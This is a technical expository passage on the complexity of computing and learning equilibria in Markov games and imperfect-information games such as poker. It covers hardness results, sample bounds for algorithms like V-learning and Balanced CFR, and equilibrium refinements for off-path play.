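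The error level at which computing an equilibrium becomes hard depends on the class of games. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others choose each action. *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) reports that a polynomial-time algorithm can reach an error of 1/m^a for any fixed a below 1. If the same hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can reach an error of 1/m.

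### One policy for every visit to a state

CCE are easy to compute in one-step games, but not always in Markov games. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that finding a stationary CCE is PPAD-hard, even with two players who move in turn. A stationary policy uses the same probabilities whenever play returns to a state. The games studied have no fixed end, and each step's rewards count half as much as the previous step's.

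When players move in turn, only one player's action at each state affects the rewards and the next state, so correlating the players' actions has no effect. Each player can therefore keep its own probabilities and randomise independently, which turns any stationary CCE into a Nash equilibrium.

To show that these equilibria are hard to find, Daskalakis and colleagues build games that work like circuits. The player who controls a state has two actions, and the probability that it plays the first is the value on a wire. Rewards and transitions connect the wires. For example, they can form a NOT gate by making a player prefer its first action exactly when the player at another state usually avoids its own first action. An equilibrium has to satisfy all the gates at once, and because the circuit contains loops, the values can't be worked out one at a time.

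This proves hardness at a constant error when no player may gain by deviating, whichever state play starts from. When the condition applies only from the starting distribution, the original proof covers errors that shrink like 1/S, or constant errors if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds. OpenAI's proof of the conjecture therefore establishes hardness at a constant error in this case too.

In a stationary policy, a state's value can depend on itself. A policy that may change with the step avoids these loops because each value depends only on values at the next step. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and halve in weight at every step. Everything after the seventh step then makes up less than 1% of the total weight, so the players can ignore it. At step 7, each state is a one-step game, and linear programming finds a CCE. The resulting values fix the payoffs at step 6, and the calculation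 repeats back to the first step. This makes it easy to compute seven tables of probabilities, one for each step, while a stationary policy requires a single table that works at every step, which is hard to compute.

Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm, SPoCMAR, that learns a step-dependent CCE of an unknown game. It stores policies that reach different states and uses them to gather data while working backwards through the steps. Unlike V-learning's output, SPoCMAR's depends only on the step and the current state, but its bound is larger, at H^10 S³ max A_i / ε³ episodes. In the earlier ten-player example, the bound is 10^17 episodes, compared with 10^8 for V-learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that players need shared randomness to carry out either algorithm's output.

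The hardness extends beyond games in which CCE reduce to Nash equilibria. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which both players affect the rewards but only one controls the transitions, so that correlation can matter. It shows that finding a stationary CCE, which depends only on the current state, is still PPAD-hard. If the players may instead share a random seed at the start and use it to draw a pair of stationary policies, they can compute a CCE efficiently. The seed can link a player's choices in different states, which a rule based only on the current state cannot do.

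### Players who learn independently

In a one-step game, players who each run their own no-regret algorithm reach an approximate CCE without coordinating. In *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) asked whether some efficient algorithm does the same for Markov games when every player uses it. A player's regret here is how much more it would have earned over all T episodes by playing the best fixed policy, which may use the history within an episode.

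No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee low regret for two players who use Markov policies, under the standard assumption that some PPAD problems can't be solved in polynomial time. For three players, the same holds for policies of any kind, assuming that randomised algorithms can't solve all PPAD problems in polynomial time either. Collecting more data can't remove this obstacle, because both theorems apply even if a central program knows the whole game and chooses everyone's policies, as long as the players randomise independently within each episode.

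The proofs concern what Foster and colleagues call a sparse CCE, which is a CCE formed by drawing one of T product policies at random and playing it for a whole episode. If all players have low regret over T episodes, the policies they used form a sparse CCE. A sparse CCE with T = 1 is a Nash equilibrium. In a one-step game where each player has A actions, T only needs to be of order (log A)/ε², but in a long game a small T allows a new kind of deviation.

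In the earlier CCE of rock-paper-scissors, a referee recommends the same random action to both players, which is a mixture of three product policies. If the players repeat the game ten times per episode and the referee draws one action for the whole episode, this mixture is no longer a CCE. A player who sees "rock" in the first round knows that the opponent will play rock nine more times, and can win all nine rounds with paper.

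Foster and colleagues generalise this example. They take a one-step game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find and let the players repeat it H times. A deviating player weights each of the T policies in the sparse CCE by how well it has predicted the opponent's actions so far. After about (log T)/ε² rounds, the player can use these weights to predict the opponent well and best-respond for the rest of the episode. If neither player gains by deviating this way, at least one of the T policies must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-step game in some round. A program can find that equilibrium by checking every policy, state and step. A fast method for finding sparse CCE would therefore give a fast method for finding Nash equilibria, unless T is exponentially large.

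This argument fails if the other players can detect a deviation and punish it in later rounds. The three-player proof therefore adds an adviser, who names one of the original players and an action for that player. The adviser earns whatever that player would have gained by switching to the action, and the player loses the same amount. The adviser can earn at least 0 whatever the others do, so threats of punishment don't work. Foster and colleagues leave open whether two players with history-dependent policies face the same obstacle. Littman and Stone's fast algorithm for exact Nash equilibria of repeated two-player games rules out the simplest ways of extending the proof to two players.

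### Episodes needed when the game is unknown

With two or three players, a learner can estimate every reward and transition from polynomially many samples, then find a sequence of policies with low regret if it has unlimited computing time. With many players, the number of samples needed becomes exponential. Foster and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about PPAD, using the bounds on payoff queries.

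The games in this lower bound have m + 1 players, and the numbers of states, steps and actions per player grow only polynomially with m. Rewards are scaled so that each player's total reward per episode lies between −1 and 1. To keep every player's average regret below a small constant divided by m, an algorithm must either produce a sequence of exponentially many policies or make 2^(Ω(m)) simulator queries, even if each query returns exact transition probabilities. Since an episode yields only polynomially many observations, independent learners need 2^(Ω(m)) episodes. In one-step games, by contrast, a player with A actions can keep its total regret over T rounds to about √(TA), regardless of the number of other players.

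### What V-learning guarantees

V-learning's players also train independently and need few episodes even when m is large. This is consistent with the bound because Jin and colleagues' guarantee applies to the policy that the players assemble after training, when they replay old policies with a shared seed.

The guarantee doesn't cover the policies the players used during training. Those were product policies, so if they always gave every player low regret, they would form a sparse CCE, which the hardness theorem rules out. V-learning controls regret within each state, but it compares actions there using estimated future values. Those estimates are based on a replayed mixture of earlier play, which can differ from how the current episode continues. A player may therefore earn much less over all of training than some fixed policy would have.

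The theorem doesn't apply to the output because the output is far from sparse. Foster and colleagues write it as a mixture of up to K^(KHS+1) product policies, where K is the number of training episodes. With K = 10^8, H = 10 and S = 100, this upper limit has about 800 billion digits. A deviating player can't work out which of these policies is in use, because the players draw a new episode at every step.

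If the players may share random numbers during play, they can achieve low regret by training for the first T^(2/3) of T episodes and following V-learning's output for the rest. This keeps total regret to order T^(2/3). With a trillion episodes, they would train for the first 100 million.

Another option is to measure regret only against Markov policies. Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm by Erez and colleagues that achieves low regret by this measure for independent players, assuming they know the game. This weaker standard can miss large gains from remembering earlier steps. Suppose an opponent picks one of two actions at random and repeats it in the next step. Player 1 earns 1/2 if the opponent's first action is A, and another 1/2 for matching its second. Every Markov policy earns 1/2 on average, while a player who remembers the first reward can always match the second action and earns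 3/4 on average.

The hardness theorems for independent learners are also worst-case results, and the games in their proofs are hard because the one-step game that the players repeat is hard. If the drivers repeat Chicken, they can avoid any regret simply by having driver 1 dare and driver 2 swerve in every round.

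## Sampling bounds for games with hidden information

V-learning and the other algorithms for Markov games assume that every player sees the current state. In a game like poker, where players can't see their opponent's cards, the number of samples depends on the number of information sets rather than the number of states. There are far fewer information sets than states, because each set can contain one state for every hand the opponent may hold.

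### What a player has to estimate

In the small poker game from the start, suppose player 2 matches a bet two times in three. Player 1 has two information sets, a high card and a low card, and can bet or fold in each. Betting with a high card earns one coin a third of the time and two coins otherwise, or 5/3 on average. Since player 1 holds a high card half the time, this choice contributes 5/6 of a coin per hand. By the same calculation, betting with a low card contributes −1/2, and so does folding with either card. Player 1's expected result is the sum of these four numbers, each multiplied by the probability that player 1 chooses that action with that card.

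If player 2 also received a card that player 1 couldn't see, the game would have more states, but player 1's problem would still consist of four numbers, each an average over player 2's possible cards.

*Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to longer games. The probability of reaching a position is the product of three factors, one each for chance, player 1's choices and player 2's choices. When player 2's policy is fixed, its factor combines with chance and the rewards into a single number for each action at each of player 1's information sets. If player 1 has X information sets with A actions at each, there are XA of these numbers, however many states the game has. The paper cites another method that estimates the whole game, including the hidden states, and needs about S²AB/ε² episodes, where B is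 player 2's number of actions.

The argument assumes perfect recall, meaning players never forget what they have seen and done. Each information set then has only one possible history of the player's own observations and moves, so a player's information sets form a tree. A player with A actions at each of H decisions therefore has at least 1 + A + A² + … + A^(H−1) information sets, which makes X large in long games.

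### A bandit with one arm for every path

For two-player zero-sum games, Bai and colleagues prove that finding an ε-Nash equilibrium takes at least on the order of

(XA + YB) / ε² episodes,

where Y is the number of player 2's information sets and ε limits the exploitability. They also give algorithms that match this bound except for powers of H and logarithms.

The lower bound comes from a game that is equivalent to a bandit problem. Player 2's actions have no effect. Player 1 makes H successive choices, each from A actions, and receives a reward only after the last one. There are A^H possible paths, and each ends in a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one path where the probability is slightly higher. Trying one path gives no information about the others, so the learner faces a bandit problem with A^H arms. With three actions and ten choices, there are 3^10 = 59,049 arms. By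 the K/ε² rule for bandits, finding a policy within 0.1 of the best takes about 5.9 million episodes, ignoring constants, and ε = 0.01 takes 590 million. With 20 choices, the number of arms rises to about 3.5 billion.

In this game, player 1 has 29,524 information sets, and XA is 88,572, only 1.5 times the number of arms. Most of a tree's information sets lie near the bottom, so the number of complete paths and the number of information sets grow at the same rate.

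The reduction doesn't require player 1 to be uncertain about its position, but hidden information can produce the randomness in the rewards. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* that rewards can be fixed functions of a hidden state, such as a face-down card, and still look random to the players.

The bound is so large because the rewards on different paths are unrelated. If the final reward were a sum of ten contributions, one for each choice, a learner would have to estimate only 30 numbers.

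### When early choices decide many rewards

Fiegel and colleagues show that the number of episodes can be larger by a factor of H if the number of actions may vary between information sets. Let A_X be the total number of actions over all of player 1's information sets, and B_Y the total for player 2. When every information set has A actions, A_X is just XA. The lower bound for variable numbers of actions is of order

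H (A_X + B_Y) / ε² episodes.

In the game behind this bound, player 1 makes only one real choice, among K actions at the first step. After that, they have one legal action at each step and receive the same reward H times. Each of the K actions starts a chain of H information sets or actions, so A_X = KH. Choosing an action whose average reward is 0.1 too low loses 0.1 × H in total reward, so the learner has to estimate each action's average reward H times more precisely. This takes H² times as many episodes as a one-step bandit, or KH²/ε² = H A_X/ε². With K = 100, H = 10 and ε = 1, this is 10,000 episodes, compared with 1,000 for A_X/ε².

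This construction fails when every information set has the same number of actions, and at least two, because the tree must then branch at every step. The early choices that affect many rewards are only a small part of such a tree. Fiegel and colleagues prove that in this case the factor H disappears from both the lower bound and the number of episodes their best algorithm needs.

### Exploring a lopsided tree

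A learner that plays episodes has to estimate losses on paths it didn't take. The standard method is importance weighting. If the learner takes a path with probability 1/8 and observes a loss there, it multiplies the loss by eight to make up for the episodes in which it went elsewhere. The estimate is right on average but varies widely when the probability is small. The exploration policy should therefore give no path a much smaller probability than necessary.

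Choosing actions uniformly at random does badly by this measure in a lopsided tree. Suppose a player walks down a corridor with three doors. At each door, the player can enter the room behind it or walk on, and walking past the third door leads to a fourth room. In each room the player makes one last decision, always at step 4, so a player who enters a room early waits there until then.

| Chance of reaching | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
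|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Balanced exploration | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Balanced exploration chooses each action in proportion to the number of information sets below it. One of the four rooms lies behind the first door and three lie further on, so the player takes that door with probability 1/4. The probability is 1/3 at the second door and 1/2 at the third. To visit every room 100 times on average, a player needs 400 episodes with balanced exploration and 800 with uniform play.

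The difference grows quickly with the length of the corridor. With ten rooms, uniform play reaches the last one in one episode out of 512 and needs 51,200 episodes, while balanced exploration needs 1,000. With 20 rooms, uniform play needs about 52 million episodes and balanced exploration needs 2,000.

Bai and colleagues count only the information sets at one step, so they use a separate exploration policy for each step. In the corridor, the player has two information sets at step 2, one in the first room and one at the second door. The balanced policy for step 2 therefore leaves through the first door half the time, while the policy for step 4 leaves through it a quarter of the time. These policies balance only the player's own choices, so chance or the opponent can still make some information sets rare.

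Their algorithm Balanced CFR uses these policies directly. CFR stands for counterfactual regret minimisation, a method that runs a separate no-regret algorithm in every information set. In each round of Balanced CFR, the players do the following:

1. For each step h, player 1 plays one episode in which it follows the balanced policy for step h up to and including that step, and its current policy afterwards. Player 2 keeps to its current policy throughout.
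2. Player 1 divides the loss it observes from step h onwards by the probability with which the balanced policy chose that path.
3. The no-regret algorithm in the information set visited at step h uses this estimate to update player 1's policy there. Information sets that the balanced policy reaches less often use smaller update steps, so a single large estimate doesn't change the policy too much.
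4. The players swap roles and repeat the procedure.

The output is each player's average policy over all rounds. A round takes 2H episodes, and the total is about H⁴(XA + YB)/ε².

A second algorithm, Balanced OMD, lowers the sample bound by a factor of H by learning from its ordinary play. It adds a small multiple of the balanced probability to the divisor in its estimates to keep them from becoming too large. It also uses the balanced probabilities to decide how far each update may move the policy.

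### Rates with and without knowledge of the tree

Computing balanced probabilities requires knowing which information sets can follow each action in the player's tree, but not the rewards or the probabilities of chance events. One pass through the tree is enough to count the information sets below each action, but in a large game even one pass can take a lot of computation.

Before these algorithms, the best known rate came from Kozuno and colleagues' 2021 algorithm IXOMD. It doesn't need the tree in advance, but the number of episodes it requires grows with the square of the number of information sets. Fiegel and colleagues improved both the algorithms that need the tree and those that don't. Their Balanced FTRL needs the tree and matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. It uses a hypothetical opponent who steers the player towards each possible next information set in proportion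 to the number of actions below it, rather than balancing the player's own choices. Adaptive FTRL works without the tree by replacing this opponent with estimates, made during play, of where the real opponent leads the player. Its updates start large everywhere and shrink in information sets that the opponent often allows the player to reach.

The last column of the table is for a game with ten steps in which each player has 30,000 information sets and 100,000 actions in total, with ε = 1. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

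| Algorithm | Episodes for an ε-Nash equilibrium | Must know the tree | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXOMD (Kozuno and colleagues) | H² (X A_X + Y B_Y) / ε² | no | 6 × 10^11 |
| Balanced CFR (Bai and colleagues) | H⁴ (A_X + B_Y) / ε² | yes | 2 × 10^9 |
| Balanced OMD (Bai and colleagues) | H³ (A_X + B_Y) / ε² | yes | 2 × 10^8 |
| Adaptive FTRL (Fiegel and colleagues) | H² (A_X + B_Y) / ε² | no | 2 × 10^7 |
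| Balanced FTRL (Fiegel and colleagues) | H (A_X + B_Y) / ε² | yes | 2 × 10^6 |
| Lower bound | H (A_X + B_Y) / ε² | – | 2 × 10^6 |

Not knowing the tree therefore costs at most a factor of H, and it is an open question whether it has to cost anything.

The differences in the table are much larger than those Fiegel and colleagues measured. They ran IXOMD, Balanced OMD and their own two algorithms on two small versions of poker and on liar's dice. Across these three games, each player has between 12 and 24,570 actions in total. After they tuned the update sizes for each game, all four algorithms performed about equally well, with Adaptive FTRL slightly behind. With the update sizes the theory prescribes, the results were hardly better than the worst-case guarantees. These games are evidently easier than the hardest trees of their size.

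The algorithms above compete with the best fixed policy, which may do poorly if the opponent changes its play partway through. *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game* (Pasteris, Savani and Turocy, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee in the same setting by comparing the learner with a sequence of K policies, each used for a stretch of episodes. If the learner knows K, its regret over T episodes is of order √(K H A_X T), up to logarithmic factors. Competing with ten policies instead of one therefore takes about ten times as many episodes to reach the same average regret. The algorithm must be given the tree, and the guarantee assumes that the opponent doesn't react to the learner's actions.

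### How many hands of poker the bound asks for

Two-player limit Texas hold'em is a useful test because its size is known exactly. Bet sizes are fixed, and each of the four rounds allows at most four bets. *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* (Johanson, 2013) gives the following counts for both players together.

| | All cards distinct | Equivalent suits merged |
|---|---|---|
| States | 3.162 × 10^17 | – |
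| Information sets | 3.194 × 10^14 | 1.380 × 10^13 |
| Actions over all information sets | 8.304 × 10^14 | 3.589 × 10^13 |

Almost all the information sets belong to the last betting round. Each contains 990 states, because a player who sees seven cards can't tell which two of the other 45 the opponent holds.

A player can win or lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start it. On a scale where the worst result is 0 and the best is 1, ε = 0.01 is then 0.48 big blinds per hand. That is a low standard, given that a player who folds every hand loses at most 0.75 big blinds per hand on average. Since poker pays out only at the end of a hand, the formula without the extra factor of H applies, and it gives

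8.304 × 10^14 / 0.01² ≈ 8.3 × 10^18 hands.

At a million hands per second, this would take about 260,000 years. A learner that treats suits as interchangeable from the start would need 3.6 × 10^17 hands, which would take about 11,000 years at the same rate.

These figures are worst-case requirements for games of this size, not a lower bound for poker. In poker, the deck is the same in every hand, betting doesn't affect which cards come next, and the payoffs follow a simple rule. A learner that assumed even some of this could learn from far fewer hands.

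### Solving limit hold'em from its rules

In 2015, Bowling, Burch, Johanson and Tammelin announced that they had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand on average against their program. By the formula above, reaching this accuracy by sampling would take roughly 5 × 10^23 hands.

The sampling bound didn't apply because the rules of poker are known. A program can calculate the chance of every deal and the payoff of every showdown, so it doesn't need to estimate them from samples. Nash equilibria are also easier to compute in zero-sum games with perfect recall than in general games. A linear program whose size is proportional to the game tree finds an exact equilibrium, and CFR finds an approximate one when the tree is too large for the linear program.

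When the rules are known, CFR repeatedly passes through the whole game tree. At every information set, it calculates how much more the player would have earned by always choosing each action there, weighted by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to that information set. It sums these amounts over all passes and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. The average policy over all passes approaches an equilibrium. One pass updates every information set using exact averages over all deals, whereas one sampled hand gives noisy information about only the few information sets along a single path.

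The difficulty was the size of the tree. Johanson calculated that standard CFR would need 523 terabytes of memory to store two numbers for each of the 3.589 × 10^13 actions. He considered this out of reach for ordinary hardware in 2013 but thought it might become possible. Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant called CFR+ and compressed the stored numbers so they could keep them on disk. They needed about 1,600 passes, or around 6 × 10^16 updates of single actions, which is about one ten-millionth of the number of hands in the sampling formula.

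Some games are too large for a program to traverse the whole game tree even once. In no-limit hold'em, players can bet almost any amount, and Johanson cites an earlier estimate of 10^71 states for one version. A program for a game of that size has to use samples or a simplified game, even though its designers know every rule.

### More than two players

With three or more players, Bai and colleagues' algorithms find a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random draw selects a complete policy for every player before play begins.

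If all players run Balanced OMD, they reach an ε-CCE of this kind after about

H³ max (X_i A_i) / ε² episodes,

where X_i and A_i are player i's numbers of information sets and actions. As with V-learning in Markov games, the bound depends on the largest single player and not on the number of joint actions. The number of players enters directly only through a logarithm. In practice, however, an extra player usually increases every X_i, because all the others can observe its moves. In poker, for example, each additional player adds many new betting sequences.

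The number of rounds still has to grow with the size of the tree, at least for learners with limited computing time. Peng and Rubinstein (2024), in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, study three players who learn independently in polynomial time. For some constant ε, the number of rounds they need to reach an ε-CCE grows almost as fast as a power of the number of information sets. This lower bound assumes that PPAD problems can't be solved even in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly more than polynomial. In one-step games with A actions per player, by contrast, about (log A)/ε² rounds are enough.

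The proof extends the argument of Foster and colleagues, in which players repeat a hard one-step game and learn to predict each other. Peng and Rubinstein start from a one-step game in which each player has private information, called a type. An approximate equilibrium in which no type can gain much by deviating is harder to find than an approximate equilibrium of an ordinary one-step game. The third player again acts as an adviser, but now also picks the type for which it thinks another player is making a mistake.

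The number of rounds has to grow with the size of the game only when players with private information also move several times. For one-step games with types, Peng and Rubinstein give a learning rule that reaches an ε-correlated equilibrium in (log A / ε²)^(O(1/ε)) rounds, however many types there are.

### Correlated equilibria over complete plans

A normal-form correlated equilibrium is stricter than a CCE because players may react to the plans they receive. In the small poker game, player 1 has four plans, since it can bet or fold with each card. One possible deviation is "when told to bet only with a high card, bet with both". With 100 information sets and two actions in each, a player has up to 2^100 plans, and a deviation can assign a different replacement to each. A learner has low swap regret if no such deviation would have improved its results much.

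Theorists long believed that no efficient method could achieve this in games with large trees, so they introduced weaker equilibria as substitutes. In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, for instance, players receive each recommendation only when they reach the information set it applies to. The next table shows how many rounds are known to be enough for a game with n end positions, according to *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues, 2024). After each round here, players learn what every plan would have earned, which is much more than they learn from an episode.

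| Equilibrium | What a deviating player may do | Rounds that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form CCE | commit to one plan in advance | order n/ε² |
| Extensive-form correlated equilibrium | change course after a recommendation during play | at most order n²/ε² |
| Normal-form correlated equilibrium | replace every plan by any other | n^(1/ε), up to logarithms in the exponent |

Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, and a separate group simultaneously found the algorithm behind the last entry. It runs several copies of an ordinary no-regret algorithm and restarts them at different intervals. For any fixed ε, the number of rounds is polynomial in n, which disproved the old belief, but the exponent of n grows as ε shrinks. With n = 1,000, the formula gives a million rounds for ε = 0.5 and 10^30 for ε = 0.1.

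Daskalakis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. Against some sequences of payoffs, every learner needs at least

exp(c × min(n^(1/14), ε^(−1/6))) rounds

to bring its average swap regret down to ε, where c is a positive constant. The bound holds for learners with unlimited computing power and for payoffs chosen in advance. It also applies to learners that see only their own path in each episode, because they have less information.

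The proof starts from a known result for one-step games with very many actions. An adversary rewards one action at a time, in an order that leaves every learner with an average swap regret of at least about 1/(log T)⁶ after T rounds. Setting this equal to ε gives T = exp(ε^(−1/6)). The adversary needs more than 4T actions, so the proof has to fit exponentially many actions into a tree of moderate size.

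Random plans make this possible. Suppose a plan consists of 10,000 yes-or-no choices, one for each situation that might arise. Two random plans agree on about half of them. Let the payoff be the share of choices that agree with a target plan minus the share that disagree. The target earns 1, and an unrelated plan earns close to 0. Among ten billion random plans, there is a 98% chance that no two score more than 0.1 against each other. The plans therefore behave almost like ten billion separate actions. Because each target is random, a learner can't prepare for it before it appears.

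As with the payoff-query bounds, the formula gives only a weak bound for games of ordinary size. With n = 10^14 and ε = 10^(−6), both terms in the minimum equal 10, and with c = 1 the formula gives only about 22,000 rounds. It does rule out any algorithm whose number of rounds is polynomial in both n and 1/ε, though such algorithms exist for the two weaker equilibria in the table.

The adversary in the proof is also not another learning player. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) restate the theorem and note that an efficient method could still find correlated equilibria without minimising swap regret. They show that finding a correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard for a broader class of games when the required accuracy is very high and the equilibrium may mix only a polynomial number of joint plans. The question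 was still open for extensive-form games in November 2026.

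## Situations that equilibrium play seldom reaches

The sample bounds for Markov games and for games with hidden information limit how much a player can gain by deviating, averaged over whole episodes. Mistakes in situations that seldom arise hardly affect this average. If play reaches a situation with probability p, and a player could gain g by playing better from there on, correcting the mistake raises the player's average total reward by p × g. In a ten-step game with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, g is at most 10. With an allowed average gain of ε = 0.1, a mistake in a situation that arises less than once in 100 episodes can't break the guarantee by itself, even if the player loses all the reward it could still earn. Situations that arise with zero or tiny probability when everyone follows the learned policies are called off-path.

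### A threat that costs nothing until someone tests it

Suppose the drivers in Chicken move one after the other, with the same payoffs as before. Driver 1 dares or swerves, and driver 2 sees this before choosing. Driver 2 plans to dare whatever driver 1 does. Against this plan, driver 1 earns 2 by swerving and 0 by daring, so driver 1 swerves and driver 2 earns 7. Neither driver gains by changing only their own policy, so this is an exact Nash equilibrium.

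Driver 2's plan is still bad if driver 1 dares, because driver 2 then earns 0 by daring and 2 by swerving. If driver 1 realized that driver 2 wouldn't carry out the threat, driver 1 would dare and earn 7. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) uses a similar game to show that a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that isn't credible.

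The mistake can be any size. If a crash gave each driver a payoff of −1,000, the same policies would still form an exact equilibrium, even though driver 2 would get 1,002 less by carrying out the threat than by swerving. Small deviations by driver 1 do little to correct the mistake. With the original payoffs, if driver 1 dares by accident once in 1,000 games, the plan lowers driver 2's average payoff by only 0.002 per game, so a learner that stops at ε = 0.01 need not correct it.

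The damage is limited in zero-sum games because an equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, which is the player's average result when both sides play optimally. As Kroer and colleagues point out, however, the policy may lose everything the player has gained from the opponent's mistakes. *Sequential irrationality and perfect equilibria* (Farina, 2024) illustrates this with Guess-the-Ace, a game from *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2006). After a dealer shuffles a deck of 52 cards, player 1 can end the game or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 1 can only lose money by making the offer, so player 1 never makes it in equilibrium. Player 2 therefore never has to guess, and any plan for guessing has an exploitability of zero. But if player 1 makes the offer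 by mistake, guessing "not the ace" earns about $981 on average, compared with about $19 for guessing "the ace".

Ruling out dominated actions would eliminate the guess "the ace" in this game, but not in a slightly larger one. Suppose player 1 can choose to give player 2 the $1,000 even after a wrong guess. Guessing "the ace" is then no longer dominated, because player 1 might give the money only after that guess. It is still unreasonable, because player 1 gains nothing by giving the money away.

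### Stricter kinds of equilibrium

Theorists have added conditions to the Nash equilibrium to exclude such play, and they call the results refinements.

A subgame is a part of the game that starts from a position every player can identify and contains everything that may follow. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the policies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium of sequential Chicken, driver 2 does the opposite of whatever driver 1 did, and driver 1 dares. In a Markov game, every state at every step starts a subgame.

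Subgame perfection may not rule out any equilibria when information is hidden. In Guess-the-Ace, neither player knows the top card, so no subgame starts after the shuffle, and subgame perfection doesn't exclude guessing "the ace".

Sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson introduced in 1982, handles this case by adding beliefs, which give the probability of each position in an information set. Each player's policy must be optimal from every information set onwards, given the beliefs there and the other players' policies. The beliefs must also be the limit of what Bayes' rule gives when every action has a small positive probability and these probabilities shrink towards zero. In Guess-the-Ace, player 1 doesn't know the card, so a mistaken offer reveals nothing about it. Player 2 must therefore believe that the ace is on top with probability 1/52, and guess accordingly. *Computing Perfect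 Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) uses a weaker condition on beliefs that is easier for a program to check.

Trembling-hand perfection, which Selten introduced in 1975, modifies the game to include mistakes. Every player must give every action a probability of at least ξ in every information set, so play reaches every situation with positive probability. An extensive-form perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of these modified games as ξ shrinks to zero. In sequential Chicken with ξ = 0.01, driver 1 must dare with probability at least 0.01. Daring in reply lowers driver 2's expected payoff, so driver 2 does it with the minimum probability of 0.01.

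In a variant called quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow for their opponents' future mistakes but not their own. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) notes that neither kind of equilibrium includes the other. Both are sequential equilibria, but only quasi-perfect equilibria exclude dominated strategies.

### Which mistakes the sample guarantees count

Jin and colleagues measure V-learning's gap from one starting state or a fixed distribution over starting states. Chen and colleagues use a stricter test, the gap from the worst starting state, but it also applies only at step 1. Neither measure requires good play in every later subgame. A policy may change from step to step, so it can play well in a state at step 1 and badly in the same state at step 7. For stationary policies in games with no fixed end, reaching a state later is the same as starting there,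 so good play from every starting state is also good play in every later subgame.

With a simulator, learning good play in every subgame would need the same number of samples, up to a logarithmic factor, as learning good play from the start of the game. The plug-in method already samples every state at every step. If it solves the estimated game backwards from the last step, its policy is an equilibrium of every estimated subgame. The game from any step onwards is itself a shorter Markov game, so the method's guarantee applies to it too, and the gap is then small in every state at every step.

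V-learning doesn't have this property, because its data come from play. In a state it has visited only twice, its policy is still close to the uniform policy it started with.

### The cost of reaching rare situations by trembling

A learner without a simulator could rely on trembles to collect the missing data, but this can take an impractical number of episodes. If a situation requires k successive actions that each have probability ξ, an episode reaches it with probability ξ^k, and N visits take N/ξ^k episodes on average. With ten actions of probability 1/100, the chance is 10^-20, so 100 visits take about 10^22 episodes, or over 300 million years at a million episodes per second.

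Larger trembles reduce the number of episodes needed but change the game. With ξ = 0.1, the 100 visits take 10^12 episodes, or about 12 days at the same rate. But two players who make ten decisions between them, each with one good action, then make at least one mistake in 65% of episodes. The best policy in such a game may do poorly against careful opponents.

Another idea is to set the same minimum probability for every complete sequence of a player's actions, so that deep situations are no rarer than shallow ones. Farina shows that this can give the wrong equilibrium. In his example, player 1 can take a payoff of 2 or enter a worse branch. In that branch, player 2 can take 0 or hand the move back to player 1, who either wins 1 or loses 2. Player 1 should choose to win 1, so player 2 should take 0.

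Now suppose every sequence must have a probability of at least 1%. Player 1 enters the worse branch as rarely as possible, so the sequence that wins 1 and the sequence that loses 2 each have a probability of exactly 1%. Since the two are equally likely, player 2 gains 1/2 on average by handing back the move. The same thing happens however small the minimum is, so the limit isn't even subgame perfect. Setting the minimum at ξ^k for a sequence of k actions solves the problem, but it makes deep situations exponentially rare again.

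The figure of 10^22 episodes applies to one way of collecting data and isn't a lower bound for all algorithms, because the policy that collects the data needn't be the one the learner outputs. A learner that controls all the players can choose the ten unlikely actions in every episode and reach the situation each time, unless chance events intervene.

### Balanced exploration and resets

A learner usually has to check many situations, and balanced exploration, which favours actions with many information sets below them, can help. The table compares it with other methods when one player makes ten successive two-way choices and the situation of interest lies at the end of one path. In the corridor, leaving the path at any choice leads to a single room, while in the full tree every choice branches again.

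| Average episodes for 100 visits | Corridor with 11 final situations | Full tree with 1,024 final situations |
|---|---|---|
| Trembles of 1% | 10^22 | 10^22 |
| Uniform play | 102,400 | 102,400 |
| Balanced exploration | 1,100 | 102,400 |
| Resets to the situation | 100 | 100 |

A reset starts play directly from a chosen situation, so reaching an unlikely situation takes no more episodes than reaching a likely one. Resets help most when the situations that need attention are already known. Visiting all 1,024 final situations of the full tree 100 times each takes 102,400 resets, the same number of episodes that uniform play needs on average.

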